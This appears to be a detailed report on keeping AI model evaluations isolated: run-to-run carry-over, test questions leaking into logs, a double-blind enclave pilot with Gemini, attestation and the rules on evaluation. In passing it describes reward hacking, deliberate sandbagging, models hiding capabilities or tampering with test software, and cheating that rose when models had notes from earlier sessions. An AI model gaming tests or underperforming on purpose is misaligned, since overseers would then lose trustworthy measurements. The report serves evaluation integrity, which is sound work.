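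Almost everything in the table enters a new run only if the request refers to it, so carry-over is usually a fault in the evaluator's software, such as a script that reuses one container to save time. Some of these faults are easy to miss. In OpenAI's automatic mode, a request can reuse an active container that appears earlier in the model's context, so a script that links two tasks may give the second task the first one's files as well as its conversation.

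According to OpenAI's *Compact a response*, a request linked to an earlier one does not inherit its system instructions, and Google's interface works the same way. If an evaluator sends safety rules in those instructions only once, the second turn includes the old conversation but not the rules.

Containers can also last longer than an evaluator expects. Anthropic saves the state of a Claude container after about five minutes without use and can restore it for 30 days, but the expiry time in the response is shorter and keeps moving, so the container may still exist after that time passes. At OpenAI, looking up a container restarts its 20-minute expiry clock, so a script that keeps checking whether the container has expired will prevent it from expiring.

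Under zero data retention, OpenAI treats response storage as off, but conversations, uploaded files and vector stores can still keep their contents, so the setting is not equivalent to a reset. According to Agno, Anthropic's code execution tool is not eligible for zero data retention.

OpenAI's reasoning models return encrypted reasoning items by default, and a program sends them back so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. Mozilla AI's *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In* describes similar encrypted data at Anthropic and Google, and notes that OpenAI also encrypts the shortened versions of long conversations. This data is part of x because the evaluator sends it, but nobody outside the provider can check what it contains.

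Mozilla AI cites an OpenAI result in which GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the model's reasoning between turns and automatically shortened long conversations. OpenAI changed both settings together, so the figures don't separate their effects. Mozilla AI has a reason to dislike these features because it is building a rival way to manage agents, but the figures are OpenAI's own. Keeping reasoning within one task is legitimate, but the evaluator's software should start each task with an empty list of earlier items so that reasoning doesn't carry over from the previous task.

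### A reset for each kind of state

Deleting the working folder does not fully reset a container. In the evaluation behind *Scientific Agents* (2026), the cloud service sometimes reused containers and cleared only that folder, so installed packages and temporary files could persist. Agents installed packages in 90 runs, and nobody had logged which runs shared a container. The researchers found no sign that any agent had read another run's results. But each run scored zero if it exceeded 35 minutes, so leftover packages might have allowed a run to pass when it would otherwise have run out of time.

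The remedy is to destroy the container after every run and start a new one from a fixed image, a saved copy of the disk that never changes. *DoGBench* (2026), a test of how well agents write documentation, used fresh containers, disguised each code repository's identity and blocked all network access except to the model provider. An evaluator using OpenAI's or Anthropic's own containers can request a new one for each task and log its ID. Later requests in the same task have to include that ID. If Claude pauses partway through a turn and the next request omits it, the agent loses its files.

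Databases and other services need new storage for each run, and the evaluator has to wait for unfinished work to end. In *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) replayed fixed tool calls in pairs of runs. The first run had a service write a value, sometimes after a delay of up to a quarter of a second. The second run set its own starting value in the service and was scored on whether that value was still there.

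With shared storage, the first run changed the second run's result in 150 of 200 pairs, which was every pair with a delay. Setting the starting value worked only when the first run's write had already finished. The number fell to zero with separate storage, and also when the evaluator waited for the write to finish, restored the value and checked it. The experiment shows why a reset can fail if it comes too early, but the delays were artificial, so 150 out of 200 is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice.

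Published benchmarks often don't give readers enough information to judge whether earlier runs affected later ones. Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed the public documents of ten benchmarks and found that eight explicitly described resetting state or deliberately keeping it. Only three gave explicit evidence that runs could count as separate trials, and six didn't mention what happened to unfinished operations. One person classified the documents, and the ten benchmarks were not a random sample.

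Each run also needs new credentials for any outside account it uses, such as an email or code-hosting account. An old account may contain messages and files from earlier runs, and a saved password would let a later agent into it. The evaluator should revoke the old credentials before the next run starts, which also stops leftover processes from using them.

The open web is the one part of w that an evaluator can't restore, but they can replace it or restrict access to it. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) replaces live search with search over a fixed collection of documents that people selected and checked, including some that are misleading. Every run searches the same material, and agents can't add to it. This makes the test less realistic, because it no longer measures how an agent copes with the whole web.

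A restricted connection preserves more of the realism. OpenAI's *Containers* lets developers turn off network access or allow only listed domains, while Claude's code containers have no internet access. These limits apply only to code in the container, so the provider's search tool can still reach the web. OpenAI's web search can be limited to cached pages, but the preview versions of the tool ignore that setting and use the live web. A cache can also change between runs, so it is a weaker control than a fixed collection.

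Randomizing the task order spreads the effect of leftover traces evenly over the models being compared, as it does with account flags, but doesn't remove the traces. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 tasks five times each, and traces from the first attempt raise the success rate of the other four from 40% to 60%. The average success rate is 56% in any order, but a model that always goes second gets more of the benefit. Comparing first attempts with later ones would reveal the 20-point gap but not a few leaks among 1,266 questions, so evaluators would still have to read the transcripts.

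### When the product is meant to keep its state

Coding assistants and personal agents often work through several tasks in the same session. Resetting everything between tasks removes carry-over, but that carry-over is part of the product customers pay for.

In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks in fresh sessions and in sequences of up to 40, and graded both the same way. Some tasks used apps on a simulated phone, and others were programming problems from real code repositories. On average across three sets of tasks, Opus 4.6 scored within 1.7 points of its fresh-session result and GPT-5.4 within 0.3, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 5.9 points lower. The three models scored almost the same on the programming tasks in fresh sessions, so an evaluation with resets would not have shown the difference that a customer would notice.

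When working through tasks in sequence, all three models also produced 20% to 60% fewer output tokens and, on the programming tasks, opened fewer files before making changes. Some of this is useful, because an agent that already knows a repository needn't explore it again. But agents also reused mistakes. One wrote a script that stopped after fetching 130 contacts, and agents on later tasks reran it without checking whether there were more. Runs whose scripts had such fixed limits succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had everything. The researchers did not assign the scripts at random, so harder tasks could explain part of that gap.

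The size of the effect depends on the product's settings. When Froger and colleagues raised the limit on retained history from 200,000 to a million tokens for the programming tasks, all three models did worse, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 15.1 points lower than it had in fresh sessions. A result measured at one history limit is therefore weak evidence for what would happen at another.

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) sets out a way to compare an agent with and without resets. In one condition, the agent resumes the same session and workspace for every task. In the other, it gets a new session and an empty workspace for each task. The model, time limit and grading are the same in both. *SWE-Residual* (2026) makes a similar comparison for coding agents that take over from another agent. It calculates the success rate from clean starts minus the success rate from leftover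 states. For example, an agent that passes 70% of tasks from a clean start and 62% from leftover states would have a gap of eight percentage points.

An evaluator can also reset everything except one item declared in advance. In its transfer tests of agents that play Minecraft, *MC-EvoBench* (2026) restores the game world to a prescribed state and lets the agent keep only a permitted record of its experience. If the agent then builds a tool again, that is evidence of what it retained, whereas a tool left in the world would only have made the task easier.

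Like sticky routing, testing without resets reduces statistical precision because tasks in one session are not independent. Casheekar and Tangirala recommend modelling the connection between such runs or counting each connected group as one unit. Froger and colleagues calculated their error bars by sequence, so their 420 programming tasks counted as 11 sequences. An evaluator who wants a precise score for a product with memory needs many separate sequences.

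## Double-blind evaluation of a Gemini model in an enclave

Even if an evaluator resets every tool and file between runs, the provider can keep the test questions in its logs. If it trains on questions it received in spring, the model it releases in autumn may have already seen them. The clean-slate condition doesn't detect this carry-over between versions because it compares accounts only at one point in time.

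### How logged questions spoil the next test

The damage to a score depends on how many questions leaked. Let p be the new model's success rate on questions it has not seen, c the share of the benchmark it has seen, and p′ its success rate on that share. The measured score is

(1 − c) p + c p′

If the model gets 60% of unseen questions right and 95% of seen ones, a leak of one question in five raises its score from 60% to 67%.

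A leak can also make a model look safer than it is. The provider might tune the model to refuse the logged prompts, but it might still answer the same requests when they are worded differently. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for adding verification hardware to AI chips, raises this concern and the possibility that a developer could train a model to underperform on particular tests.

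*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of contamination. It reports that Xu and colleagues (2024) found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models, and that Schaeffer and colleagues (2026) found that leaks inflate the scores of larger models more. Neither study traces a leak to an evaluator's API calls, so they are evidence of how leaked questions affect scores, but not of how often logging causes leaks.

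The usual protection is a promise of zero data retention, which at OpenAI doesn't cover uploaded files or stored conversations. Evaluators should also check the contract for exceptions for data the provider must keep by law and for content a filter has flagged as abuse. The abuse exception matters most to safety evaluators, because a filter may flag most of what they send.

An outsider can't tell whether the provider keeps the promise, because the response is the same whether or not the server also writes a copy to disk. An evaluator could plant a question about an invented fact and ask the next model the same question. A correct answer would be strong evidence of a leak, but a wrong one would be only weak evidence against it, because a model can easily fail to memorise something it saw once.

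*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) doubted that anyone could verify zero data retention and found it unclear whether providers applied it to external evaluations. Some benchmark creators therefore never send their best questions to an API. The creators of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld the fully private set.

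### What each side wants to hide

Bucknall and colleagues define the conflict with sets. P_M is what the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_M is what it needs from the evaluator. P_E and R_E are the same for the evaluator. The two have a mutual privacy problem when

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

Each side needs something that the other wants to hide. An evaluator may need access to the weights, which the owner guards because losing them would be expensive and dangerous. The owner may need to see the test questions to monitor the evaluator. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an owner wants to know that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits and handling its access securely, and the easiest way to find out is to watch what the evaluator sends.

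Testing through an API settles the conflict in the owner's favour, because the evaluator gets little more access than a customer and the owner can read everything. Bucknall and colleagues found that most of the technical proposals they reviewed also protected only the owner's secrets. They attribute this partly to bargaining power, since an owner who dislikes an evaluator's terms can refuse a voluntary test.

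One reasonable objection to secret tests is that the public can't judge the quality of an evaluation it can't see. Bucknall and colleagues suggest an accreditation body to vet evaluators. Another objection is that developers know their own models best. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues think that giving evaluators more access and information would bring most of the benefit of the developer's help. That seems right for facts about the model, but the developer still can't correct mistakes in an evaluation method it never sees.

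### Who took part in the pilot

On 27 August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a test that hid the questions from Google DeepMind and the model's weights from the evaluators. The test ran in an enclave, a hardware-protected computing environment whose contents the machine's operator cannot read.

The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, cheap model from 2025. AVERI, a nonprofit auditing institute founded in January 2026, tested it with unpublished prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. The nonprofit OpenMined provided PySyft, the software that connected the parties.

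OpenMined had tried the idea in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AISI. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes that trial, which used a model, GPT-2, and biology questions that were already public. Trask and colleagues add that it used only five rows of the dataset. The trial tested whether the parties could approve each other's computations, but neither had anything to lose if the protection failed.

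### The seven steps

Trask and colleagues set out the procedure as follows:

1. The model's owner gathers the weights and the inference code, which is the software that runs the model. The evaluator gathers the questions and the code for testing and analysis. Both confirm that they want to go ahead.
2. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. This party can turn the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
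3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of the software it is running.
4. If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, each can upload a mock model or benchmark for the other to practise on. They can skip this step if they use a standard interface.
5. Each party uploads its private material and its code, and may black out secret passages in the code.
6. Each party reads the other's redacted code and approves it or turns it down.
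7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to whichever party or parties they chose beforehand.

Blacking out code would normally defeat the purpose of reviewing it, because a hidden passage could copy the questions to the provider. Trask and colleagues note that even secret code consists of elementary operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, which are not secret themselves and can't reach the network. To prevent leaks, a tool called syft-restrict checks that every hidden passage uses only operations on an agreed list.

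A permitted operation could still write a question into the model's output, so who receives the output matters. In AVERI's test, only AVERI could decrypt it.

| Item | Where it comes from | Who can read it | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Google | Google | The enclave's copy becomes unreadable |
| Questions | MLCommons through AVERI, or the Singapore institute | The evaluator's side | The enclave's copy becomes unreadable |
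| Answers | The model | The evaluator | They leave the enclave in encrypted form |
| Memory key | The chip, at each start | Nobody | The chip destroys it when the enclave stops |
| Signing key | Secrets burned into the chip | Nobody outside the chip, if the manufacturer keeps no copy | It stays in the chip |

Deletion here mostly means destroying encryption keys. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk with keys that exist only in that memory, so anyone who copied the disk would have no key to decrypt it after the enclave stopped.

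*Double Blind Evals* states in its overview that only aggregate scores leave the enclave, but it also reports that AVERI's staff evaluated the outputs in the experiment, so the full answers evidently left the enclave in this test. This isn't a fault, since the staff had to read the answers to grade them, but AVERI then had to keep both prompts and answers safe on its own machines.

### Benchmarks, overhead and results

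AVERI's prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark. No model had ever processed them. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

Nobody published a safety score for Gemini. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and a few small-scale figures. Trask and colleagues don't state how many prompts AVERI used, and they give the benchmark's version as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another. The pilot is therefore evidence that two organisations can run such a test, but outsiders can't learn from it how Gemini behaves.

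Trask and colleagues take the often-repeated overhead of less than 5% from a 2023 NVIDIA article about its H100 chip, which the pilot used. They report no timings for Gemini inside and outside the enclave. Even if the true overhead were several times higher, it would hardly matter for a few hundred prompts. The legal agreements and the code review took far more effort, and each new pair of organisations would have to repeat much of that work.

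Model size is a more serious limit, because the pilot ran on a machine with a single H100 and the largest models need many chips working together. Trask and colleagues say their next step is encrypted clusters.

AVERI took no payment for the work, according to MINT Research. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts API credits from several, including Google DeepMind.

### From the chip's key to a measurement of the code

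Before sending secret questions to an enclave, an evaluator should have more than someone's word that the machine is one. Attestation is meant to provide that evidence through a signed report on the code. At the factory, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each processor, which uses them to derive its signing key. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

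When the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. In the usual scheme, the hardware combines these hashes into a running value:

Rᵢ = H(Rᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(Lᵢ))

Lᵢ is the i-th layer of software, H is the hash function, and the double bar joins two values. Changing one character in any layer changes that layer's hash and every R after it. The last R therefore identifies the whole stack, from the firmware up to PySyft.

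The chip signs a report that contains R, a random number n that the evaluator has just chosen, and a public key k that the enclave created at startup. Because n is new, nobody can reuse an old report. The evaluator uses k to set up the encrypted connection, which only the enclave described in the report can complete. Google Cloud offers software for such connections that lets a client program check the enclave before sending a prompt.

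To interpret R, the evaluator has to know which code produces it. Trask and colleagues address this with reproducible builds. The developers publish their source code and make sure that anyone who compiles it gets the same file, and so the same R. An evaluator can compile the code or rely on someone else who has, since one honest person publishing a mismatch is enough to expose substituted code.

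The lowest layers, in the processor's firmware, are closed, so the evaluator has to trust Intel or AMD. This risk is limited because all customers get the same firmware, and a cloud company therefore cannot use it to target one evaluator.

### Where the pilot still relied on Google

The pilot fell short of this design in three ways, all of which Trask and colleagues disclose. Some of Gemini's inference code used proprietary components that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI went ahead knowing that it could not inspect all the code or restrict all of it to the list of permitted operations. Outsiders cannot reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system because they require private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

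Enclaves protect a customer as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't collude. That assumption is harder to accept here because the cloud company belonged to the same corporation as the model's owner, and so had an interest in the test. Google also supplied the code that AVERI couldn't read and vouched for the machine that ran it. These facts matter more together than any one of them does alone. The announcement's unqualified claim that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is stronger than the technical report supports.

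The pilot was still a clear improvement on an API, where one logging setting left on by mistake could put the questions into a training set. Someone at Google would probably have had to subvert the system on purpose to read AVERI's prompts. That may be enough protection for an evaluator who worries more about carelessness than fraud.

### What attestation leaves unproved

Attestation identifies the code in the enclave but not the weights, which the provider uploads privately afterwards. A provider could therefore load a safer model than the one it sells without changing R. Including a hash of the weights in the report would help only if customers could check the same hash on the public service, which an ordinary API doesn't allow. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each model version an arbitrary ID, which would reveal nothing about the model. But unless hardware ties the ID to the weights,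 this still relies on trusting the provider. In the meantime, an evaluator can send some non-secret questions to both the enclave and the public API and compare the answers with a model identification test.

Attested code can also be faulty. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm's audit of enclaves in which Meta processes WhatsApp messages. It advises measuring all critical data and never trusting unmeasured data. For example, if the attested program reads the address to which it sends results from a settings file after startup, anyone who can change the file can redirect the results, and the attestation report will still look normal.

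Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help to test very capable models, because a model that altered its own weights or test software would change the hash and immediately halt the machine. This seems too optimistic, because the hardware computes R as the software loads, and later changes to a program in memory don't affect R. Their own example of an administrator who logs in after attestation and edits the code shows the same problem. Stopping a model that tampers with its environment would take separate, continuous checks.

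Attestation of one machine also doesn't cover the rest of the public service. Gemini ran in the enclave without the public API's router, accounts and traffic, and Trask and colleagues don't say which safety filters, if any, ran with it. A routing fault like Anthropic's in August 2025 could not have shown up in such a test. Attestation can cover more than it did here. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service with a public attestation policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the runtime and the system prompt. Such a policy would rule out a hidden change to any of them within the enclave, but a router in front of the enclave could still send some customers elsewhere.

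### A design for looking inside the model

The pilot let evaluators see only prompts and answers, which isn't enough to answer some safety questions. For example, evaluators might not be able to tell whether a model is hiding a capability during tests or still has dangerous knowledge that training was supposed to remove. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, proposes an enclave that also gives evaluators signals from inside the model.

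The design adds a standard interface to the enclave that lets the evaluator request measurements of the model's internal computations without receiving the raw weights. It also adds a controlled exit that limits what leaves the enclave, so that an evaluator can't reconstruct the model from many small measurements. The paper describes three ways of distributing trust among the parties, so that providers with different concerns might take part.

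Even modest access of this kind would let evaluators run isolation tests with fewer queries. An evaluator who can see that a model gives the right answer a probability of 70% doesn't need to ask the question a hundred times to estimate that figure. The evaluator could then compare two accounts using probabilities instead of samples, which removes most of the noise, although batching would still cause tiny differences. Bucknall and colleagues note that such probabilities can also help an attacker work out details of the model's architecture, and suggest handling that risk through contracts.

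The paper rates the underlying enclave technology as ready for production, but nobody has built or tested the measuring interface it proposes. The pilot's trouble with Gemini's proprietary components suggests that the interface will be hard to build. An interface that accesses a model's internals has to fit each provider's inference code far more closely than one that only passes prompts in and answers out.

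### Services that keep nothing and cannot single anyone out

An enclave set up for a special test hides the questions from the provider, but the provider still knows who is testing and prepares the model for the test. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac, instead limits what Apple can learn about anyone during ordinary use.

VentureBeat summarises the five requirements that Apple set out for its *Private Cloud Compute* in 2024. The closest to a clean slate is stateless computation, which means that the service uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards, not even in logs or for debugging. The guarantees must also be technically enforceable, staff must have no privileged access to running machines, and outside researchers must be able to verify the software.

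The remaining requirement is non-targetability. As Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) explains, an attacker who has compromised a few machines must not be able to steer a particular user's requests to them. Evaluators have the reverse concern, that a provider might steer their requests to an unusually good machine.

In the notation of the clean-slate condition, statelessness removes the account's history h from what the server can use, and non-targetability removes the identity a from routing. A phone can still add personal details to a prompt before sending it, and a server could still recognise the text of a public benchmark without identifying the sender. Researchers might find a rule for recognising benchmarks in published software, but not if the model had learned to recognise them in training.

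In June 2026 Apple began running part of the service on Google's cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes protections that go beyond those of the double-blind pilot. For components that could leak user data, attestation rests on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so no single company can vouch for them alone. Apple also records the hardware in a permanent ledger that can only grow, and promises to publish all the compiled programs. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, by Google engineers Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), adds that the two companies built an open-source version of the software that hosts the enclaves. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview, so results from the early months might not reflect the finished design.

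Google has a similar service, Private AI Compute. As The Hacker News (2025) reported, relays run by other companies hide a request's origin, and anonymous tokens keep user authorisation separate from inference. The security firm NCC Group found that timing in the relays could unmask users under certain conditions. Google rated the risk low because traffic from many users creates noise. An evaluator who sends thousands of requests on a regular schedule would probably stand out more than an ordinary user.

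A service that runs in an enclave can still retain data between sessions. In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* announced persistent memory that works across a user's devices. This may keep the memories private, but an evaluator would again have to deal with account memory, this time in a system designed to prevent outsiders from inspecting it.

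### Which design suits which evaluator

The double-blind enclave suits evaluators who mainly need to protect their questions, such as a government institute with a classified test on biological weapons or a benchmark group that wants its reserve questions to stay usable for years. They should insist on what the pilot lacked, especially an attestation check that doesn't go through the provider. The ICML design would be better for testing hidden capabilities, if someone builds it.

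A stateless, non-targetable public service would be much better than either of these for finding out whether a provider treats testers like everyone else, because both of those depend on a session that the provider sets up for the tester. An evaluator could use the public service as an ordinary customer, and the attestation report could include a hash of the weights that every other customer could also check.

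*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use. For commercial APIs, part of the reason is that providers would have to give up logs, which help them find faults, and account histories, which help them spot misuse. A provider could move its filters into the enclave, where they could still block individual requests and report only totals. But it would then be unable to detect a customer who spreads an attack over many harmless-looking prompts, so it may be right to refuse this arrangement for the most dangerous models.

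## What published standards and rules require

Published guidance mostly does not require providers to offer a clean slate. Four documents from 2025 and 2026 describe how third-party evaluations should work, but none includes a check on whether an account's history, a shared cache or the provider's routing has affected the results. Many providers will probably not offer a clean slate unless a standard or a law requires it, because they have good reasons to keep logs and account histories.

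OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) advises the people who test the company's models. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, written by government bodies in nine countries and the EU. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes what the industry body's member AI companies do or have considered doing. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators.

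| Subject | OpenAI | International Network | Frontier Model Forum | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account history | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Caching | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Routing | Nothing | Record the provider and any known serving details | Nothing | Nothing |
| Logging | Report the set-up, budget and validity checks | Keep all inputs, outputs and settings | Document the methods | Record what evaluators access |
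| Equal treatment | Run a baseline in the interface customers use | Reflect real conditions of use | Use a representative model | Nothing |

The entries in the last row would help an evaluator test something close to the public product. But unlike Artificial Analysis' Integrity Terms, none of them forbids a provider from recognising an evaluator and serving it better than a customer. All four documents are also voluntary.

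### The hazards on OpenAI's list

OpenAI lists five hazards that can distort a score: reward hacking (getting credit through a shortcut), sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), refusals, contamination (the model has seen or can look up the answers), and broken problems, such as a task with a missing file.

Reward hacking can substantially change an evaluation's result. In a test of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI cites, METR first estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR counted only successes without reward hacking.

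Carry-over can have effects of a similar size. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, notes from earlier sessions more than doubled one model's rate of cheating. OpenAI may have left carry-over off the list because it had in mind evaluators who test models before release, often through specially arranged access on accounts with little history. But OpenAI also asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its coding product. In February 2026, account-level checks in Codex were sending some customers' requests to an older model. An evaluator who followed OpenAI's advice then could have had requests rerouted in this way, and the list doesn't mention that hazard.

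Two of the listed hazards partly cover carry-over. OpenAI's definition of contamination includes answers an agent finds while browsing, so it would cover a correct answer an earlier run left on a public site. OpenAI also wants reports to state the number of test items that refusals spoiled. That number would reveal a filter that blocks requests, but not a router that sends them to a weaker model.

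For a controlled comparison of two models, OpenAI's playbook recommends keeping the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and using the same harness, or a fixed set of harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its tools, instructions and memory. The playbook doesn't recommend keeping the account fixed, so an evaluator could test one model from a new account and the other from an account with a safety flag and still meet every condition. It also encourages harnesses that preserve the model's progress over a long task. This is sensible within a task, but the playbook doesn't advise evaluators to clear the memory before the next one. A report could cover both gaps in two sentences by describing what the account had done before the test and what was in memory when each task began.

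### Comparing a score with a published one

The International Network pays more attention to how a provider serves a model. Its guide says that the same model may have materially different capabilities from one provider to another, for example because of lower numerical precision or a shorter context length, and that batch effects make answers vary even at temperature zero. Evaluators should keep complete logs and record the model version, the provider and all relevant settings.

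The guide mainly covers automated tests of capabilities. It leaves out tests of safeguards and refers readers to other sources for the problems specific to testing agents. Account flags and leftover files cause the most trouble in these two kinds of tests.

The guide recommends splitting a benchmark, with about 70–80% of the questions for tuning prompts and settings and 20–30% for the final score. This keeps the evaluator from fitting the prompts to the questions that count, but both parts can still run from the same account, which could create carry-over. For example, if 75 of a biology benchmark's 100 questions are for tuning, five rounds of tuning would send 375 biology questions from the account before the final 25. If the provider counts risky requests by account, the final answers could pass through stricter filters than a new customer's would. An evaluator can avoid this by running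 the final part from a separate organisation's account that has the same access.

To detect degraded serving, the guide recommends that evaluators compare early results with the developer's published score, or with other published evaluations, and investigate any large gap. This is good advice for evaluators who run an open model on their own machines, where a gap often means a setup error. It works less well when the published score is itself in doubt.

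Suppose a developer publishes a score of 80%, but the service ordinary customers get would score 70%. If the provider recognises the evaluator and gives it the better service, the evaluator also measures 80% and finds nothing wrong. Comparing these two scores doesn't test whether customers get the same service as the evaluator. The scores would also match if the model had seen the benchmark in training, because that would inflate both.

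An evaluator with an ordinary account who measured 70% instead of the published 80% wouldn't know which figure was wrong. They might look for a fault in their own set-up and adjust the prompts until the score reached 80%. With Llama 4 Maverick, the discrepancy arose because Meta had advertised another version's score.

The check is also statistically weak. The guide recommends doing it with the "exploratory" questions, and gives two to five as an example. If serving problems have reduced a model's success rate from 80% to 60%, it will still get at least four out of five questions right about a third of the time. A larger sample would fix this, but it wouldn't resolve the doubt about the published score. To resolve that, the evaluator needs results from an account the provider doesn't recognise.

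The network's guide builds on a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's practices as preliminary and voluntary. Three of the guide's principles follow the draft: results should be comparable, tests should reflect real use, and evaluators should control costs. NIST took comments until 31 March 2026 and asked which important practices were missing. It has apparently not published a final version, so there may still be time to add a recommendation on separating accounts.

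### Access to versions that customers don't get

The Frontier Model Forum says that evaluators trying to replicate a company's results may need a "near-identical" version of the model and full documentation of the original test, which it admits is often hard to achieve. For tests that evaluators design themselves, a representative version may be enough, but the forum doesn't specify how they could confirm that a version is representative.

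The forum calls variation between identical runs "unavoidable". That seems too strong, since Thinking Machines later got 1,000 identical answers from an open model by having it add numbers in the same order each time.

The report's confidentiality rules mostly protect the company. Assessors should follow strict data-handling protocols and receive only the minimum information necessary. The report includes no matching duty for the company to protect the assessor's test questions, an imbalance Bucknall and colleagues had criticised a few months earlier.

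Charnock and colleagues are more specific about what evaluators should get. Each of their levels includes everything in the one before:

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Answers, reasoning text, earlier checkpoints, a version without safety training, switches for the filters | System prompt, list of safeguards, basic statements about internal tests |
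| AL2 | Fine-tuning, control over sampling, token probabilities, the filters' responses | Tool settings, detailed test methods |
| AL3 | Internal activations and gradients, full access to the filters | Full internal test reports, detailed breakdown of the training data |

AL2 would help most with isolation tests, because token probabilities reduce the number of questions needed and the filters' responses would show when a filter had intervened. The paper doesn't propose giving evaluators the same data for an ordinary customer account, so they might be able to compare only sessions that the provider had set up for testing.

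In this scheme, an evaluator who can use only the commercial product falls below AL1, in the category "no external access before deployment". That ranking makes sense for measuring a model's capabilities, because the public version's filters can hide dangerous abilities and its rate limits can prevent large tests. But only the commercial product shows what customers receive, so an evaluator with AL3 access to a special version would still need an ordinary account to check that.

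### Binding rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and places extra duties on the most powerful ones. Companies can choose to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how they can demonstrate that they comply with the Act.

The Code comes closer to a clean-slate requirement than the voluntary guidance does. Appendix 3 of the Code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network notes. Internal validity generally means that a result was caused by what the test varied and not by something hidden. An evaluation whose results depend on an undisclosed account flag would lack internal validity, and another laboratory without the flag would struggle to reproduce the results. A company that has signed the Code could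 therefore reasonably be asked to show that its test sessions were isolated, although this is an inference from the Code's general terms.

External validity means that results also hold in the real world. A clean-slate test alone can't show this for customers whose accounts have memory and a long history.

Under the Code, external evaluators are entitled to "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues interpret this, unofficially, as potentially meaning best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and their three levels correspond to these standards. They also report that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations under the Code, whereas outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. More time would make isolation tests easier, because evaluators could repeat them on different days and use several accounts.

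Measure 3.5 of the Code covers models already on the market. According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires companies to let external evaluators use the versions with the fewest safeguards and see the model's reasoning. This helps evaluators look for hidden dangers, but again the version they test is not the one customers get.

The legally binding power to evaluate models comes from Article 92 of the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, can evaluate a general-purpose model when the information it has already gathered is insufficient to judge whether the provider complies with the Act, or when it is investigating systemic risks at EU level, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Providers that refuse a request for access face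 fines.

Detailed rules followed in 2026 with Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755. Its opening recital confirms that the Commission can request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, and its contents include the technical means of access, the selection of experts, the protection of confidential information and the procedure for fines. The institute's summary does not mention logging, caching or equal treatment, but rules on technical access could affect all three. The law firm CMS reported that the draft also allowed the Commission to demand access to model weights and hosting infrastructure.

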